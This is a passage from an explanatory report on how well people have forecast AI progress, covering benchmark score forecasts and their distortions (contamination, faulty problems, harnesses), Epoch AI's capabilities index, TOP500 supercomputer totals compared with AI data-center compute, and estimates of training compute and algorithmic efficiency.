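| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

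RE-Bench has a different scale from the other benchmarks. A score of 0 matches the code that the model starts with and 1 matches a human expert's reference solution, so a score can exceed 1. Epoch AI estimated the upper limit at 1.82. Some respondents forecast scores above that, probably without having considered the limit.

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts mostly right, except for Cybench. At the time, the OSWorld result was listed as 66.3%, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the median forecast's error. With the corrected figure, four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only barely. Any remaining tendency to underestimate progress was far weaker than in 2022, and five benchmarks that tend to rise together are too few to establish that there was one.

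The survey's timing also helped the forecasters. While responses were still coming in, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results for 413 people, of whom 275 answered after the announcement and 138 before. Two thirds of the respondents therefore already knew about the biggest jump of that period and had to predict a further rise of only 17 points on FrontierMath, while the earlier respondents had to predict a rise of 39.

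Two of the misses fit the S-curve. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs from real software projects, some respondents predicted a score near 90%, reasoning that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the curve. On Cybench, many didn't extrapolate and wrote only that the tasks were hard. Others wrongly expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks for fear of scrutiny. In log odds, the crowd expected about twice the actual gain from o3's score on SWE-bench Verified, and about half the actual gain on Cybench.

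Some individuals tended to overestimate scores instead. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had submitted her forecasts a week before o3 and called her results the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people underestimate scores. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't show whose long-run view is right, since someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they mean little.

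*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario's authors estimate that progress was about 65% as fast as they predicted across all their quantitative predictions, which also cover compute and money.

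Their result on time horizons was better, though it depends on which prediction one grades. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the forecasting model behind the scenario. Compared with the published curve, which contained an error, they were growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace, or about a third slower.

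### Too low again in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts' forecasts resemble those of 2022 more than those in the AI Digest survey. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The best model had solved none of these problems when *LiveCodeBench Pro* first appeared. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

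Progress expected to take five years had arrived at once, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems and 14% means about two. A 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. Since the state of the art counts only the best single model, it jumped from one problem to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose by two. Even so, the forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, because under the question's rules the answer could no longer fall below 33%.

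The panel's next benchmark forecast had a similar result. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

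Time horizons have no ceiling at 100%, so the S-curve cannot be the reason. The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, amounts to one doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, which Planned Obsolescence (2026) puts at a little under two doublings a year. The forecast therefore matches an extension of the long-run trend, although the recent trend was steeper.

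Even forecasters who had done well in 2025 had to revise upwards in 2026. In January, when the longest time horizon at 50% success was just under five hours, Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and that she would now guess over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models. She was persuaded by the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She had joined METR by then, so this is an insider's judgment.

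A similar reversal took place on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems harder than those in the AI Digest survey for 2025. The top score in December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. In the spring, after GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38%, the median forecast for the end of 2026 in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* was still between 60% and 70%, and traders gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. By mid-June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave a score of at least 80% a 98.9% chance. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). These markets are small, but their traders were following the subject closely, and the price moved by tens of points in weeks.

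The underestimation shrank a great deal among people who follow AI closely and forecast a year ahead, and it nearly vanished in their forecasts for 2025. Broad panels of experts were still too low in late 2025 and in 2026, and at least some of the close followers are too low again. Forecasts seem to lag behind changes in the pace of progress, rather than reflect a fixed bias that forecasters either have or have overcome. They were too low after the pace picked up in 2022 and 2026, and about right in 2025, when most forecasters had just seen a large jump and adjusted to it.

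### What can distort a score

All of these comparisons treat the published score as the true outcome, but that score can be too high or too low for several reasons.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's problems or answers, which inflates its score. If a model has memorized a share c of the answers and solves the rest with probability p, its score is c + (1 − c)p. Suppose real ability rises from 50% to 60% while the memorized share grows from zero to 10%. The score then rises from 50% to 64%, so progress looks 40% faster than it was. Constant leakage would distort the trend less, but leakage from old public benchmarks tends to increase over time.

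Test designers can avoid this by using new problems. LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding new contest problems. ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability that Epoch AI describes, uses events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have been trained on the answers. However, scores from different months are then based on different problems. If the new ones are harder, a model that has improved may show no gain.

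Faulty problems mostly lower scores, because they count correct solutions as failures. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, selecting ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so scores were distorted upward as well as downward.

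The audit helps explain a result that puzzled Epoch AI in the survey for 2025, where scores stopped near 81% even though forecasters' reasons for expecting almost 90% seemed sound. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were to blame, since earlier analyses put their share at 5% to 10%. With 16% faulty, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, so 81% would be close to the ceiling. The ceiling isn't strict, though. Between them, the models in Epoch AI's own runs had solved 87% of the problems, so some must have passed faulty tests, either because their solution happened to match what the test required or because they had seen the original fix. Scores much above 84% are therefore doubtful evidence of skill.

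Repairing a benchmark also makes its earlier and later scores harder to compare. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Scores before the repair were probably too low, which made progress look slow, and some of the rise after it comes from the change in the test. The Manifold market's rules allow such an update if the difficulty is comparable, so traders had to forecast the corrections as well as the models' performance.

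Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For example, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores from the same day in September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

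Neither score is wrong, but only the standard one, which the foundation treats as like-for-like, belongs in a comparison over time. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. A rise from there to 62.7% is a gain of about 32 points, and a rise to 99.9% would be more than twice that. Mixing harnesses in this way overstates progress, but never replacing an old, clumsy harness understates it, because companies also improve the software around their models.

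The number of tries a model gets has the same effect. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The rules of the Manifold market exclude scores obtained by automatically grading many answers and keeping the best. They also require that the machine cost no more than paying a person to do the same task equally well. Steinhardt's contest had comparable rules for MATH, including a ban on calculators. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code. That was far above the 69.6% that counted as the record on 30 June, but it would not have qualified under those rules. Forecasters who overlook such rules can miss the outcome of a question even if they predict the technology correctly.

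Finally, the choice of benchmarks matters, because forecasting popular ones in areas where AI is improving makes general progress look too fast. The 2021 contest included a test of robustness, which was the only benchmark with disappointing results. The 2025 survey covered coding, hacking, computer use and mathematics, because its organisers wanted to track skills useful in AI research. Laboratories also work hard on some of these tests. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score.

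Benchmarks can also understate progress. Once a benchmark is nearly solved, people replace it with a harder one on which models initially score close to zero. A chart of the newest tests therefore shows models failing at most things and hides how much they have already mastered. Switching to a new test also puts forecasters back at the flat bottom of an S-curve, where extending the recent trend in a straight line gives a forecast that is too low. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated progress partly because they were asked about new, hard tests.

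Even within software, forecasts of models' time horizons depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a time horizon of years to decades on tasks that need little new thinking and whose results are easy and cheap to check. For models of the same year, Cotra guessed a time horizon of over 100 hours on METR's less precisely specified tasks.

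### Combining many benchmarks in one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round the limits of single benchmarks. It combined 37 of them when Cotra described it on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, and Epoch AI can add more as they appear. The idea is to assume that every benchmark has its own S-curve and that each model sits at some point along a common scale of ability. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

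score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply its scores rise with ability. A computer program looks for the values of C, D and a that best match all the published scores together.

Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, both with a_b equal to 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0. A newer one scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, both of which correspond to an ability of 2. The newest has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, which gives an ability of 4. Ability therefore rises by 2 from each model to the next, even though the old and newest models took different tests. If all three models had taken both tests, scores would have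 risen by 38 and then 10 points on the easy test, and by 22 and then 46 points on the hard one.

This largely solves the ceiling problem, because a trend can continue after models reach the top score on a test, provided that newer and harder tests overlap with it. Errors peculiar to one benchmark, such as a lucky run or a few broken problems, matter less when dozens of benchmarks are combined. The index also makes straight-line forecasts more sensible, because the method has already removed the bend that each test's limits produce.

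The index cannot remove errors that many benchmarks share. If models have seen the answers to most public tests, or if harnesses improve everywhere at once, the index rises with the scores. It also depends on which benchmarks are included, so an index built mostly from mathematics, coding and exam questions measures performance on those. The formula assumes that every benchmark's curve ends at 100%, which is false for a test like SWE-bench Verified. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer gets a middling value that describes neither skill.

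The units have no meaning outside the index either. A ten-point step is the same size everywhere only under the logistic formula, and another S-shaped formula would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Whether progress looks steady or accelerating can therefore depend on the formula, at least when the change of pace is modest. Cotra avoids this problem by converting index values back into benchmark scores. She estimated that an index value of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, then lowered her guess to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top.

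Her forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 and almost exactly what the existing trend of 15.5 points a year implied. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had come out less than ten months earlier, so the trend implied a score of about 166. Progress on the index in 2026 had so far roughly matched the trend, yet in the same months the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 19% to 98%, which startled the people betting on it. Much of that surprise may have arisen because scores on a test rise fastest in the middle of its range and because faulty problems in this one were corrected, with no change in the underlying pace of progress. Time horizons are harder to explain this way because they have no such steep middle, and the forecasts made for them in early 2026 were also too low.

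## Supercomputer rankings

Six of the ten resolved compute questions in the Metaculus tournament concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Forecasters overestimated how fast the machines' combined speed would grow. That error matters for AI only if the combined speed follows the computing power available to AI developers. Whether it does depends on how the list measures speed and which machines are on it.

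### How a computer gets on the list

A computer's owner runs a program called High-Performance Linpack and submits the result. The program solves the equation

Ax = b,

where A is a table of n × n known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers, and x is a column of n unknowns. The table is dense, meaning that almost none of its numbers are zero, so the program has no blanks to skip. It splits A into two triangular tables, after which it can work out the unknowns one at a time. The splitting takes about 2n³/3 additions and multiplications. If the run takes t seconds, the score is roughly

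R = 2n³ / (3t)

operations per second. Owners choose n themselves. A larger n usually gives a better score, because the machine spends more of its time calculating and less of it moving data.

One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is a thousandth of that, and a teraFLOP/s is a thousandth of a petaFLOP/s. JUPITER, a German machine, passed one exaFLOP/s in a run of two hours and seven minutes (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*). By the formula above, it solved about 22 million simultaneous equations. The run seems to have used all 5,884 of JUPITER's nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), and Lockwood thinks no practical program is likely to repeat that.

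Linpack is a poor guide even to performance on much scientific work. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list since June 2026, reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s on Linpack. On a second test, which depends more on how fast memory can supply data, it reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s, or 1% of its Linpack score, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Lockwood argues that most real scientific programs are similarly limited by memory speed.

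### Forecasts of the list's total

In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)*, forecasters predicted the combined Linpack speed of the TOP500 supercomputers at several dates. For the first date, the median forecast was about 3.17 exaFLOP/s, 13% above the actual 2.8. For the second, the median was about 4.07, 34% above the actual 3.04, which was below the forecast's lower quartile of 3.44.

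Metaculus' records of this question lack dates, and two copies disagree. The earlier copy gives results of 2.8, 3.04 and 4.86 exaFLOP/s, which fit the TOP500's totals for June 2021, November 2021 and November 2022. The later copy gives 2, 3.04 and 7.82, but the 2 is just the bottom of the range on which people forecast. A rise from 3.04 to 7.82 would have required almost 5 exaFLOP/s of new machines in about a year, when the only new machine that sustained at least one exaFLOP/s added little more than that. The later copy's results are therefore probably wrong. The 3.17 median also comes from that copy, so it is less certain than the 4.07.

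The larger forecasting miss is about the size of one computer. The Next Platform, a trade publication, noted in November 2021 that the new list still had no exascale machine. The first one, Frontier, arrived the following May. A machine of exactly one exaFLOP/s would have raised the November total from 3.04 to 4.04 exaFLOP/s, almost the median forecast. Forecasters may well have expected Frontier six months too early. If so, they misjudged one laboratory's delivery schedule, which is almost no evidence about AI.

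In a longer-term question, Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate*, 26 forecasters predicted the total's average yearly growth over the three years to November 2023. The median forecast was 51.4%, with the middle half of the probability between 37.1% and 66.6%. Metaculus resolved the question at 38%. The November totals for 2020 to 2023 were about 2.4, 3.0, 4.9 and 7.0 exaFLOP/s, which give average growth of about 43%. Including the June lists lowers the average to about 39%, so Metaculus may have used both the June and November lists. Both averages are below the median forecast but inside the middle half.

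The question about totals also has two unresolved dates, with median forecasts of 20.8 and 78.4 exaFLOP/s. The tournament's longest horizon suggests that the nearer date is the end of 2026. If so, the forecast was very close, since the total in November 2026 was 19.57 exaFLOP/s, but forecasters may have revised that median after 2021.

### Why AI uses shorter numbers

The TOP500's rules require 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number has about 16 significant decimal digits. A simulation of the climate or a nuclear weapon may feed each result into the next calculation millions of times, so small rounding errors can grow.

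Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers. Each training step adjusts the model using a small random sample of the data, so the adjustment is already an estimate. Rounding adds a little more noise, much of which later steps can correct. Developers therefore do most of the multiplication in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which have about one to four significant digits, and keep higher precision for the sums in which small errors would accumulate. Shorter numbers take less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are much smaller, so a chip can hold many more.

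Lux, a supercomputer that the chipmaker AMD and the US Department of Energy developed mainly for AI research, can do 317 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). It peaks at 20 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 40 in 4-bit, which is 63 and 126 times as fast, but only its 64-bit performance counts toward its TOP500 rank. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports a score of 220.79 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking.

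TOP500 also publishes a test called HPL-MxP, which rewards mixed-precision arithmetic. A computer first solves the equations roughly with short numbers, then corrects the answer. For example, to solve 3x = 1 with two-digit arithmetic, it could start from 0.33. An accurate check shows that 3 × 0.33 falls short of 1 by 0.01. Solving 3d = 0.01, again with two digits, gives a correction of 0.0033, and the sum, 0.3333, is right to four digits. Repeating the correction gives more correct digits. Nearly all the work happens in the first, rough stage, so fast low-precision circuits raise a machine's score considerably.

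The next table shows the five fastest machines on the June 2026 list and CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank. Speeds are in exaFLOP/s, and ranks are in brackets.

| System | Linpack | Mixed precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 (1) | 7.92 (4) | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan | 1.809 (2) | 16.7 (1) | 9.6 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 (3) | 11.4 (3) | 8.4 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 (4) | 11.6 (2) | 11.5 times |
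| JUPITER | 1.000 (5) | 7.92 (5) | 7.9 times |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 (21) | 3.3 (7) | 24.4 times |

(TOP500 calculated El Capitan's gain from an older Linpack score of 1.742.)

LineShine has no accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do many simple calculations at once. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) links LineShine's small speed gain in mixed precision to this design. JUPITER matches LineShine in mixed precision with less than half the Linpack score and less than half the electricity. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 GPUs, on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast in mixed precision.

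HPL-MxP's mixed-precision arithmetic is closer to AI work, but the benchmark solves equations and does not train a model. Its rules have also been loose. Lockwood recounts that a Japanese institute ran the test on one computer in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the computer appeared in the ranking twice, at sixth and tenth.

### The machines that never appear

Submitting results to the Top500 is voluntary. According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), Chinese national laboratories and a major supercomputing center at the University of Illinois boycott the list, though they may run Linpack when they test a new machine. Lockwood adds that AI companies and hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest cloud data centers, never really started submitting.

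Some companies do submit their systems. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with Nvidia H100 GPUs, was seventh in June 2026, and SoftBank submitted CHIE-4. But most companies have little to gain from submitting. A Linpack run occupies a whole cluster for hours, a good score attracts few AI customers, and publishing it would reveal something about the cluster's size to competitors.

New chips also appear late on the list. At the end of 2025 Strohmaier, one of its three long-time editors, noted that machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were only starting to appear, and suggested that scientific centers felt uneasy about them. Lockwood, who had worked at Microsoft and recently joined a data-storage company, disagreed. He said the centers couldn't get the chips because suppliers were filling AI companies' orders first. The only Blackwell machines he found on the list used servers with eight GPUs,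 while the largest AI data centers were filling up with racks of 72.

Changes in who submits to the TOP500 can look like changes in computing power. Lockwood wrote in late 2025 that China had stopped submitting. Seven months later the Chinese system LineShine, previously unlisted, entered at the top and added more than 2 exaFLOP/s to the total. Even so, China had 18 machines on the list in November 2026 and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). These counts are unlikely to reflect the two countries' real shares of the world's large computers.

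### The lists of 2026

The total rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaFLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026, an increase of 25%. LineShine and a new machine at the Italian energy company Eni account for about three quarters of the increase.

TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November that only 27 of the 500 machines on its list were new, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", and that the ten fastest had not changed. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives further figures.

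| | June 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined speed | 18.74 exaFLOP/s | 19.57 exaFLOP/s | +4.4% |
| Speed of the 50th machine | 49.85 petaFLOP/s | 55.81 petaFLOP/s | +12% |
| Speed of the 100th machine | 21.85 petaFLOP/s | 22.74 petaFLOP/s | +4% |
| Speed of the 500th machine | 2.66 petaFLOP/s | 2.86 petaFLOP/s | +7.3% |

Two newcomers, South Korea's HANGANG in twelfth place and Lux in fourteenth, supplied about two thirds of the rise in combined speed.

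TOP500 explained the standstill by saying that growth "has indeed shifted toward AI factories", its term for enormous clusters that run AI. As evidence, it cited an estimate that five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), which quotes TOP500's statement, adds that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other parts hard to get.

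This explanation is plausible for 2026, but it cannot account for the whole slowdown. A year earlier, Strohmaier said that growth had slowed tremendously and that the list's editors had no proof of why. The Next Platform writes that supercomputers fell off their old growth curve "many years ago". Had they stayed on it, the fastest machine in late 2025 would have had a theoretical peak of about 8 exaFLOP/s, whereas El Capitan's was 2.8. Purchasing cycles also matter. Lockwood notes that scientific centers have typically replaced their machines about every five years, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which houses Frontier and Lux, does not expect its next flagship until 2028. Even without the AI boom, the list could have changed little in a half-year between large deliveries, though not necessarily this little.

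### How much computing the list misses

Epoch AI measures the capacity of AI data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide the same AI computing power. According to ITPro, the 96 large sites it tracked in November 2026 had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware reports more than 15 million for the whole world, so one of the two outlets is probably imprecise about what its figure covers, but either figure is adequate for a rough comparison.

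The TOP500's total is based on measured speeds in 64-bit arithmetic, so it isn't directly comparable with a figure based on an H100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about one petaFLOP/s. Multiplying that peak by 15.8 million would give 15,800 exaFLOP/s, or about 800 times the TOP500's total.

A fairer method uses H100s' performance on Linpack. The TOP500 counts the processing blocks inside GPUs as cores. Eagle has 132 of these blocks and 12 ordinary processor cores per H100, so its 2,073,600 cores imply 14,400 H100s. Its Linpack score is therefore 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, 15.8 million H100s would reach about 620 exaFLOP/s, or roughly 30 times the list's total.

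This is probably too high, because many of the chips are newer, and newer AI chips use less of their circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic. The same method gives about 33 teraFLOP/s on Linpack for each B200 in CHIE-4, although a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s for AI. If every chip in the AI data centers were a B200, their combined Linpack speed would be about 230 exaFLOP/s, or 12 times the list's total. Chips with hardly any 64-bit circuitry would lower that speed further.

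For AI, a comparison in low precision is more useful.

| Basis of comparison | TOP500 (exaFLOP/s) | AI data centers (exaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, all chips like H100s | 19.6 | 620 | 30 |
| 64-bit, all chips like B200s | 19.6 | 230 | 12 |
| Low precision on both sides | 200 | 6,300 | 30 |

The last row assumes that the listed machines run ten times as fast in low precision as on Linpack, which is close to El Capitan's gain, and that AI chips sustain 40% of their 16-bit peak. Either figure could be off by a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that every chip is working, and it may count a few clusters in both totals. Even allowing generously for these errors, AI data centers have at least ten times the computing power of the 500 listed machines combined, and probably several tens of times as much.

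The gap is also widening. The list's total grew by 31% in the year to November 2026. According to ITPro, Epoch AI found in February that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The first figure covers all the machines on the list and the second only new sales, but if sales keep growing at that pace, the total computing power of installed AI chips will soon grow almost as fast.

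### What the ranking can still tell a forecaster

The best argument for the TOP500 is its long public record. Its editors have published it twice a year since 1993, always with the same basic test, Linpack, and each entry is based on an actual run. Epoch AI's totals are estimates of what companies own and cover a much shorter period. Few measures are better suited than a published Linpack total to a forecasting question that must resolve without dispute.

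The listed machines also use many of the same chips as AI companies. In June 2026, 107 of them had GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The Next Platform calculated that machines with accelerators supplied 86.2% of the list's theoretical peak speed in November 2025. Nvidia's GPUs accounted for 51.3% of that speed, AMD's for 37.8% and Intel's for 10.9%. The Next Platform thought this split might be a leading indicator for the wider market.

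Those shares depend on very few buyers, though. El Capitan and Frontier provide about two thirds of AMD's share, and Aurora provides nearly all of Intel's. The US Department of Energy bought all three, so the split reflects its choices more than demand from AI companies.

The list could become more relevant. Lockwood saw supercomputing centers reorganizing around AI in 2025, and Lux is an early result. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, is also taking over the list from its three editors and might modernize the rules. The current rules forbid the Ozaki scheme, even though it uses low-precision circuits to produce answers as accurate as 64-bit ones.

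The TOP500 is now a misleading measure of AI's growth. In 2026 its total and AI computing power moved apart, at least partly because AI companies were buying hardware that would otherwise have gone into listed machines. The November total had barely grown, even though the largest build-out of computing power so far was under way. Because AI's growth can itself hold the total down, the ranking is more misleading than a noisy or unrelated measure would be.

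In 2021 the list was less misleading than uninformative, since one late machine could account for most of the forecasters' largest error.

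## Training compute and the price of chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has an advantage over the TOP500's combined speed because it counts only work done for AI and includes machines whose owners never submit them to a ranking. It also has a regular relationship with model performance. But developers of leading models rarely publish the number, and the best model is no longer always the one trained with the most compute.

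### How to estimate it

One method starts from the model. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Training compute is therefore roughly

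C = 6 × N × D.

Some models switch on only part of the network for each token, and for those N counts only the active part.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters, about the size of the largest in Meta's Llama 3 family, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer used 16,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 65 days (5.6 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the second formula also gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but guessed 30% utilization would get 2.7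 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter too low but tolerable for a quantity that grows several-fold a year.

### Why compute predicts performance

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that link compute to a model's error in predicting the next token. A common form is

error = E + a × C^(−α),

where E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by 11%, and another factor of ten cuts what remains by 11% again. Improvement thus depends on how many times compute has multiplied, so researchers plot it on a logarithmic scale.

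Prediction error is still some way from usefulness. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link compute to a broader measure, a scale of capability built from 38 benchmarks by the same method as Epoch AI's index. They fitted

capability = k × ln(C) + b

to three families of Llama models. Each family shares one recipe of algorithms and data, so compute is the main thing that varies within it. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

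The relation seems to hold for larger models too. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, draws a trend through eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and extends it to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed on the trend or slightly above it.

Compute has also grown quickly and fairly steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year. If that continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. By the formula above, 5-fold growth adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability a year. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so compute accounts for around half of the gain.

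### Doing more with the same compute

Most of the other half comes from efficiency, which researchers usually express as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Estimates of this factor vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 6-fold a year for algorithmic progress. An earlier paper by Ho and others, from 2024, gives about 3-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the 2024 paper as the standard reference but estimates 16- to 60-fold.

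| Yearly fall in compute needed | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training only (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), with data from 2012 to 2023 |
| 6-fold | Models at the frontier of capability, after subtracting what compute explains |
| 16- to 60-fold | The cheapest models to reach a given level between 2023 and 2025, including gains from later training |

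For the 6-fold figure, Ho and colleagues took k (0.168) from the Llama families and calculated how much of each frontier model's capability its compute would explain. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The result is very sensitive to k: it is 4-fold with the value from the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

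MIRI's figure measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level, the post identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to the decline. The median of these lines gives 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60-fold. Developers who are catching up know what is possible and can learn from a stronger model's output, so they may well progress faster than the leaders. The higher figures therefore conflict less with the 6-fold estimate than they appear to. Some of the difference is probably noise, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that each line rests on only a handful of models, and that the approach has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold. One reader of MIRI's post also objected that recent models are more likely to be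 tuned to benchmarks. The post forecasts 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's review offers a guess of 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

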